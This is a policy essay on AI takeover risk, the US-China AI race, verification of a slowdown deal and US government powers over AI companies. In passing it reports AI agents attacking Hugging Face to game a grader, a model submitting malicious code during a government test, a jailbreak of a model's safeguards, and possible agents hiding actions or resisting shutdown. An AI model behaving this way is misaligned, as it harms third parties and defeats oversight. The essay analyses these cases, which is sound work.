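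The July incident supports Christiano's explanation of why a model might cheat. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get a better grade. But the explanation doesn't establish how likely cheating is to grow into a takeover, or why that would happen within three years.

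A panel of forecasters expected much slower progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting events) answered 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before the summer's incidents.

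These dates do not directly contradict Christiano, because an AI system could be a mediocre lawyer or teacher and still be extremely good at hacking, which would matter much more in a takeover. Still, most people who expect AI to need another twenty years to match good professionals would presumably be surprised by a takeover in 2029.

Recent experience is a reason to distrust the slower forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd put the figure at $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath,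 a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

The panel's dates should therefore probably be earlier, though we cannot tell from an error over 18 months how large the error will be over twenty years. Todd's results are much weaker evidence about takeover, because he scored forecasts of what AI could do and earn, and someone can underestimate a model's mathematical ability but still be right that it will not attack anyone.

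Human extinction would require AI to take control and then either kill everyone or change the world so much that nobody could survive. None of the incidents provides evidence about that last step, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgement. Trump's position is strongest here if he means that nobody has shown extinction to be likely. But he said that these things "won't happen", which nobody knows for certain.

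### What would raise or lower the risk

Several observations would make a disaster more likely:

- Agents start hiding their actions from people, and not just from an automated grader.
- Agents resist when someone cuts off their access, instead of waiting.
- Similar attacks happen in ordinary use, with the safeguards on.
- A company's progress speeds up sharply without a matching increase in computing power, while fewer and fewer code changes need a person.

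Good behaviour would be most reassuring if it continued when models could not detect that they were being tested. It would also be reassuring if monitoring systems reliably caught attacks that researchers had planted, or if AI took over more research at several companies without speeding up their progress. A year without incidents would be weaker evidence, because the record would look the same if agents had become better at hiding misbehaviour.

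OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions. It could check this fairly easily with the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had solved before July. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could give them to each new model in a properly sealed system and publish how many agents stop and report the problem.

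## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

Trump's main reason for not slowing down is that "whoever wins AI wins". He has never spelled out the argument, but it needs four assumptions:

- AI has a finish line, or at least gives the leader a lasting advantage.
- China is close enough to take the lead if American companies slow down.
- China would not slow down as well.
- Nobody could check whether China was keeping a promise to slow down.

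If all four are true, the argument is strong. But if being first brings no lasting advantage, the United States could lose its lead for a while and then regain it. If China is far behind, American companies can take more time. If China would agree to slow down and the United States could verify that it had, neither country would have to give up its position.

### What the winner would win

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to expect the AI race to reach a point where one side has won. Once an AI began rapidly improving itself, a rival that started slightly later might seem to have no chance of catching up.

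But a lead measured in months does not grow just because progress speeds up. If Chinese companies follow the same path eight months behind, they will reach each level of capability eight months after American companies. The gap in capability could be enormous during those months, but it would be temporary unless the United States used the time to stop China from catching up, perhaps by hacking its data centres or gaining enough military advantage to force China to accept American terms. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and their rivalry continued for another forty years.

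Anthropic considers the lead more important. Its paper on how the contest might stand in 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules for it. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, disputes two of the paper's assumptions. One is that transformative AI is only a year or two away, which people in the field have been predicting since at least 2017. The other is that its effects would spread almost at once, so the leader could quickly change the military balance.

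ChinAI is right that past predictions failed, but most forecasters have recently underestimated AI, so those failures are a poor guide to the next two years. The doubt about how fast AI would spread is more convincing. An army has to buy new equipment, test it and learn to use it, which usually takes years, and a rival eight months behind may catch up before the leader's soldiers benefit. Hacking is an exception, because an AI agent can use a new skill immediately.

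Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a more modest case for a lead, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This argument doesn't depend on the AI race having an end point. A defender with better models can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them, which is a good reason to stay somewhat ahead but not to go as fast as possible.

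Trump's slogan is also based on the assumption that the winner would control the AI. The first country to reach superintelligence might lose control of it if nobody has solved alignment by then.

### How far ahead American companies are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them and the best American models is a rough measure of the lead. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the top open-weight model on 3 December on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one measure of capability, found in mid-2026 that the most capable open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

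*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests. The private tests are probably the better guide, because a model cannot have seen the questions during training. The paper also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which counts against the idea that China has been closing the gap steadily.

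These comparisons can miss strong models on both sides. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If the claim is true, China is closer behind than its open-weight models suggest. But the leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is longer than public tests can show.

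Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) warns against the simple story that "China will assuredly catch us in AI". It argues that the long-term result depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue from AI to pay for further investment. This helps American companies as long as they earn more than Chinese ones.

Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" is therefore hard to defend for models but much easier for chips.

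### Chips, smuggling and copying

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would supply 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites and The Decoder reports. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

This makes it surprising that Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic's first explanation is that Chinese companies get American chips anyway, by smuggling them or renting computers in foreign data centres. Its second is that they copy American models through distillation, training a model to imitate the answers of a better one. Anthropic says these companies have used thousands of fake accounts to collect those answers.

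Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in blaming their success on theft. But Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips, has the opposite interest, and he now supports the smuggling claim. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he had come to believe people were smuggling computers containing the chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

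Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The US government has been tightening that access. The most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy is the H200, a second-tier model, and China has ordered few. On 16 November the Commerce Department added restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

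Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that the United States should preserve its advantage in computing power for as long as possible, protect its secrets from spies and compete hard on applications. The safety laws it considers, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require the biggest companies to disclose how they work. Disclosure need not slow a company's training, so the article is a good reply to David Sacks's fear that safety laws will lose the race, but it doesn't answer objections to a deliberate slowdown, which would use up some of the lead.

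### How much time a lead can buy

As an illustration with invented speeds, suppose American companies are eight months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 16 months. In that time the Americans would make eight months of progress, so their safety researchers would have eight more months to work than they would have had at full speed.

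More generally, if American companies work at a fraction *a* of full speed and Chinese companies at a larger fraction *c*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*c* − *a*) months. The extra time is (1 − *a*) times that.

| Lead | American speed | Chinese speed | Lead lasts | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | half | full | 16 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | three-quarters | full | 32 months | 8 months |
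| 4 months | half | full | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | half | three-quarters | 32 months | 16 months |

If China does not slow down, American companies can take only as much extra time as their lead before China catches up, however gradually they slow down. This is the strongest form of Trump's case, because Amodei wants an extra year or two. If American companies had an eight-month lead and slowed to half speed to gain an extra year, they would end up four months behind China. Two extra years would put them 16 months behind. Safety would suffer too, because Chinese companies would reach dangerous levels of capability first, without having taken the extra time.

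If every leading American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, the United States would lose less than a fifth of an eight-month lead. The race argument is a reason to limit a slowdown that the United States makes alone, but it doesn't rule out a short one.

In the last row of the table, Chinese companies slow to three-quarters speed, and the same lead would give 16 extra months, which is within Amodei's range. Chinese companies that copy American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly, and better enforcement of chip controls would hold them back further. The three-quarters figure is a guess, because nobody knows how much of China's speed depends on American chips and models. But the possible effect on China's speed is a good reason for Amodei to want export controls and a slowdown together.

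### Why a deal would change the best choice

The United States and China could both slow down, which would give researchers more time without changing who was ahead, but each country would be tempted to cheat.

Suppose that safe AI is worth 100 points, which the two countries split equally if they go at the same speed. If one races while the other slows down, the one that races gets 80 of the points. Suppose also that the risk of a catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing, is 10% if both slow down and 30% if either races. These numbers are also invented. Each cell of the table gives the average result for the United States and then for China.

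| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| **United States races** | 56, 14 | 35, 35 |

If neither country can see what the other is doing, racing is the better choice for the United States whatever China does. By racing, the United States gets 56 instead of 45 if China slows down, and 35 instead of 14 if China races. The same is true for China. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 35, though both would have preferred the 45 they would get if both slowed down.

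If each country can quickly detect cheating and speed up in response, neither can race alone for long. The choice is then between 45 and 35, and slowing down is better for both.

Imperfect checks could be enough. A country that cheated, with a chance *q* of going undetected, would get 56*q* + 35(1 − *q*) on average. If *q* is below 10/21, or about 48%, that is less than the 45 it would get by keeping its promise. A stricter deal, or a larger payoff from cheating, would require better checks.

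The table also shows why the China argument depends on how dangerous AI is. If Trump is right and there is no risk, both countries get 50 whether they both slow down or both race, and cheating is worthwhile even with a small chance of success. If racing carried a risk above about 44%, neither country would want to race alone, even unobserved. Between those two levels of risk, a deal can work only if each government can check that the other is complying.

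### What inspectors could see

Before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, the blog Continuations proposed that the United States and China limit how much new computing capacity they build. It argued that recursive self-improvement needs huge amounts of new capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it considerably. In response to the objection that the two countries don't trust each other, it noted that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't either.

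American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, and a very large data centre is also hard to hide because it needs a great deal of land and electricity. But inspectors would also need to know what the computers were doing. A company could move chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model, and the building would look the same from above. It could also find a better training method, which would need no new building. Inspectors enforcing a limit on new capacity could therefore detect a country building much more than it had promised, but not one using its existing computers in a forbidden way.

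Embedded evaluators could see inside a company, but the Chinese government would have to let them in, and the Americans would have to believe the evaluators' reports. Neither government seems likely to agree to that soon. A deal on data centres is therefore more realistic than one on the speed of research, even though that speed is what worries Amodei.

### What China has said and done

Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss the dangers of AI. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping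 human constraints and that an intelligence explosion (very fast recursive self-improvement) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

A Communist Party theory journal has now published some of the fears that Trump calls a hoax, but China's Foreign Ministry dismissed such fears in September. Either the official position changed within two months or different parts of the government disagree. The journal also has no power to compel companies to act.

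A more cynical explanation for the warnings is that the country that is behind gains the most if the leader slows down. China would therefore have a reason to call for caution even if it did not believe in the danger. Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). If he is right, China's interest might disappear once it caught up, which would be an argument for making a deal while the United States still leads.

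China's conduct so far suggests that it takes some risks seriously but does not intend to slow down. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both presidents had rejected American technology companies' calls for slower development. The Chinese government can hold back a product when it wants to. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, though those rules largely concern political content.

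To make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This is better evidence of concern than a speech, because few companies would choose to make their product worse at something. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot then published the weights, which cannot be recalled.

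Official statements are therefore weak evidence that China would slow down alone, and slightly better evidence that it would discuss a joint slowdown. They make it harder to claim that China would certainly refuse a joint slowdown, especially since Trump has not offered one.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials were already planning to discuss the dangers of AI when Trump dismissed those dangers at Doonbeg. According to The New Daily, Reuters had reported that lower-level officials from both countries would meet in mid-September to discuss AI risk. The meeting seems to have become part of the preparations for Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI alongside trade. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue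 amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent led the American effort and focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that he said in his opening remarks that AI should remain "always under human control". The two governments agreed to set up the channel and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both points in *Urgent* (2026). The White House added that the countries would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but Xinhua kept calling it AI.

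ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an AP report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. By 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

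Bessent described the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" AI, as EconoTimes paraphrased him in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security, though the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.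 Disputes over chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Bessent reported the most definite result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new agreement is broader and could prevent a terrible mistake, but it covers only military uses of AI and doesn't limit how fast companies improve the technology.

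These talks have not produced anything that would stop either country from racing. But they weaken the claim that no deal with China is possible, because the two governments have agreed to warn each other about incidents and to compare testing methods. A more ambitious agreement would require both. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

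### How Coxon and Amodei answer

Coxon accepts that China would be a problem if the United States slowed down alone. He told NBC that without international coordination, "we risk running the same race with China, which could be equally dangerous", CP24 reported. Because of that race, Coxon wants a deal with China, while Trump wants to go faster. Coxon's answer is persuasive if inspectors can check compliance with a deal, but he did not explain what Americans should do if China refuses one.

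Amodei worries that Chinese companies could pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", but he believes coordinated pacing would give researchers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". American companies would use part of their lead to work on safety, while export controls kept China from catching up.

The plan is coherent, but a lead of four to ten months is shorter than the year or two he wants, so he needs the controls to slow China substantially or China to join in. His company's complaints about smuggling suggest that smugglers have been evading the controls on a large scale.

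Anthropic's six-week delay will provide a little evidence about who is right. If American companies slow down and the gap on private tests shrinks by as many months, Chinese companies don't depend much on American progress, and Trump's argument is stronger. If the gap shrinks by less, the United States can slow down more without losing its lead than the simple calculation implies. But one company's delay may be too small to show up in the tests, and its American rivals may not slow down.

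China's new standards will be informative once they apply to a powerful model. If they made Moonshot or Alibaba postpone a model for several months, that would be much better evidence than further essays in *Qiushi*. The US and Chinese governments could also test verification without promising to slow down. Each could choose one large data centre, let the other estimate from outside how many chips it contained and how much of their time went into training, and then let inspectors in to check the estimates. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at a summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could discuss such a test.

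## Whether the US government already has enough control over AI companies

On 14 September, Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and said his administration had already used it on Amodei, but he didn't say how. He was most likely referring to 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The one meant for the general public stayed offline until 1 July.

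That episode shows that officials can stop an American company from offering a model to the public, at least for a while. They have much less control over how companies train models and use them internally. No federal law specifically requires a company to report that its AI agents have attacked someone.

### Two orders from the president

Trump's December 2025 order targeted state governments, not AI companies. He told the Justice Department to create a task force that would sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order depends on lawsuits, the threat of withholding funds, and persuading Congress to override the states.

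California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, would require such reports within 72 hours. If the Justice Department defeated laws like these and Congress did not replace them, federal and state governments together would have less control over AI companies than they have now.

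Trump became more interested in oversight after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a process for new models:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
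- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly denies creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes a shift away from alignment and towards protection from threats such as cyberattacks. The classified tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that often deceived its own developer but had only ordinary hacking ability would not be covered.

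### How Commerce switched off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

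The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter was probably issued under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover information as well as goods, and treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce can impose them on a company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

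Export controls are an awkward fit for an AI model that customers use remotely. A customer in France who uses Fable sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but the model stays on the servers. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology." Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software in this way. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

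The two sides also disagree about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said this made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was judging its own product, but if the tests are right, withdrawing Fable took very little away from hackers.

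Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let the company restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Commerce can bring the controls back if the company breaks those promises.

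Trump can therefore fairly say that his administration stopped Amodei's company from doing something it wanted to do. But officials worried about people misusing the model, whereas the September warnings were largely about what AI might do by itself. Within weeks of its return, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the British government's test. A check on whether users can get past a model's safeguards would not have revealed this behavior.

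### Licensing in practice

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the model's release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

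Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. He made the case in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and at greater length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He admits that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that once the government had switched off Anthropic's models, every other company had to treat the government's requests as orders. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same conclusion in June.

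According to lawyers at Just Security, an online law journal, the White House keeps insisting on the word "voluntary" because a compulsory licence would need either a basis in an existing law, which the June order does not cite, or a new law from Congress. They expect the courts would quickly block a licence that had neither.

Conner is right about how the companies behave. OpenAI had wanted an open launch but gave it up two weeks after Anthropic's models became unavailable. But the arrangement is weaker than a real licensing system because it depends on companies choosing not to challenge it in court. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June and had strong reasons to settle quickly. A company with less to lose might sue and might win.

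This arrangement is also worse for the companies than licensing in one respect. An applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria and can appeal, whereas AI companies got a framework that the administration finished around the start of August and has refused to publish. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued. On 30 October the White House's cyber office replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing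 Framework* reports that the office refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well on them and attackers could learn from them. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know which models the framework covers, how officials choose the trusted partners, or whether a company may share its model with a foreign government. Conner lists that last question as open, and it matters because the British institute that caught Mythos 5 misbehaving is part of a foreign government.

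Conner also imagines a president secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He has no evidence that this has happened, but because the framework is secret, outsiders couldn't tell if it had. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration showed the framework to some companies but largely left out open-source developers.

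### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The government also has power as a customer. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That label normally applies to suppliers that a hostile country might use for sabotage, and it keeps them out of defence work. OpenAI signed its own contract for the Pentagon's classified systems almost immediately afterwards. Anthropic challenged the label in court and was still fighting it in June.

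The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for part of what it did. Voters elect the government, not Amodei, to decide how the armed forces operate, and officials could buy from another company if they found Anthropic's conditions unacceptable. Calling Anthropic a security risk went well beyond changing suppliers, and Rozenshtein considers the label legally dubious.

This quarrel makes it harder to accept the government's stated reason for the June action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials might be punishing a company they disliked. Officials may also have been genuinely alarmed, since Amazon, a major investor in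 Anthropic, had little reason to invent a flaw in the company's product. These explanations are very hard to tell apart because the government has published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

The Pentagon used its power here to remove a limit that an AI company had placed on its own product. Government buyers can also demand stricter standards. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. That gives companies that want their business a reason to meet the standard, although officials can relax it whenever they want a particular model badly enough.

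### Investigations and lawsuits

Since Trump's remarks, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done more than any other federal agency to question AI companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation had begun in the summer. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

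The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could be quite useful against a company that promises to test its models thoroughly and then doesn't. But a company can reduce its risk of deceiving customers by promising less, which would be bad for safety. The commission also generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this power.

Criminal law is hard to apply to the events that alarmed Amodei. In the June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. That covers a criminal who sends an AI agent to rob a bank, but OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict any of them, however careless they had been.

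A civil lawsuit does not require such an intention. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, other companies will have a financial reason to be careful, without officials having to guess in advance which safeguards matter. However, lawsuits are slow, and they deter a company only from causing harm it could afford to pay for. The hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei forecast would exceed what most companies could pay.

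California brought this case under its own authority while Trump was trying to limit the states' role in AI, so the case is odd evidence for his claim that the federal government already has all the power it needs.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump and technology executives signed an agreement at the White House on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Jensen Huang, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord also covers protection against AI entering systems without permission, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary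 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The AI accord copies a method that American law already requires for company accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made large public companies have outside auditors check their financial controls, with a board committee overseeing the work. An executive who knowingly signs a false report can go to prison. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no such penalty.

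He said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they have an equally good motive to keep quiet about failures they share, and milder versions of OpenAI's July incident had happened at other companies.

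Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". The companies were also already taking some of the steps, or had promised to. The accord's most significant sentence may be its concession that it could eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump signed it two weeks after writing that AI needed no guardrail but himself. But earlier on the day he signed, he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and the accord doesn't limit how fast companies may improve their models.

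### What these powers miss

The table compares the main powers with three things that people worried about AI want governments to be able to do.

| Power | Limit releases | Oversee training and internal use | Learn about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Can stop an American model within hours if it runs on the company's servers | Probably only by restricting foreign staff | Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity |
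| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days' early access, if the developer agrees | Developers can ask whether an unfinished model is covered | No duty to report |
| Criminal law | Punishes deliberate crimes | Little use if nobody intended harm | No duty to report |
| FTC | Can act against deceptive or unfair practices | Can demand documents for an investigation | Can demand documents, usually afterwards |
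| California's SB 53 | Requires published safety plans | Requires summaries of some risks from internal use | Reports within 15 days |
| September accord | Voluntary controls | Voluntary controls and audits | Reports to the company's own board |

The government has the most power over a model's release, but only if the company keeps the model on its own servers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the Commerce Department can order the company to take them down but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The law firm Paul Weiss warns that action after a release may fail, especially with open-source models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. Even a new law might not solve the problem because, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight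 AI Regulation Gauntlet*, a series of Supreme Court rulings has left Washington only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models.

Reviewing releases leaves a gap in oversight of AI companies' internal use of models. On 7 July, after weeks of government attention to GPT-5.6, Axios learned that the model could go on general release. The same day, OpenAI began the test in which its agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, so a review of releases would not have covered them. It would also miss recursive self-improvement, which does not depend on a release.

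The lack of a duty to report incidents matters for a similar reason. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May, six weeks before the attack, but no federal law required them to tell anyone outside the company. SB 53 probably did not either, because its definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths and injuries. It does include a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

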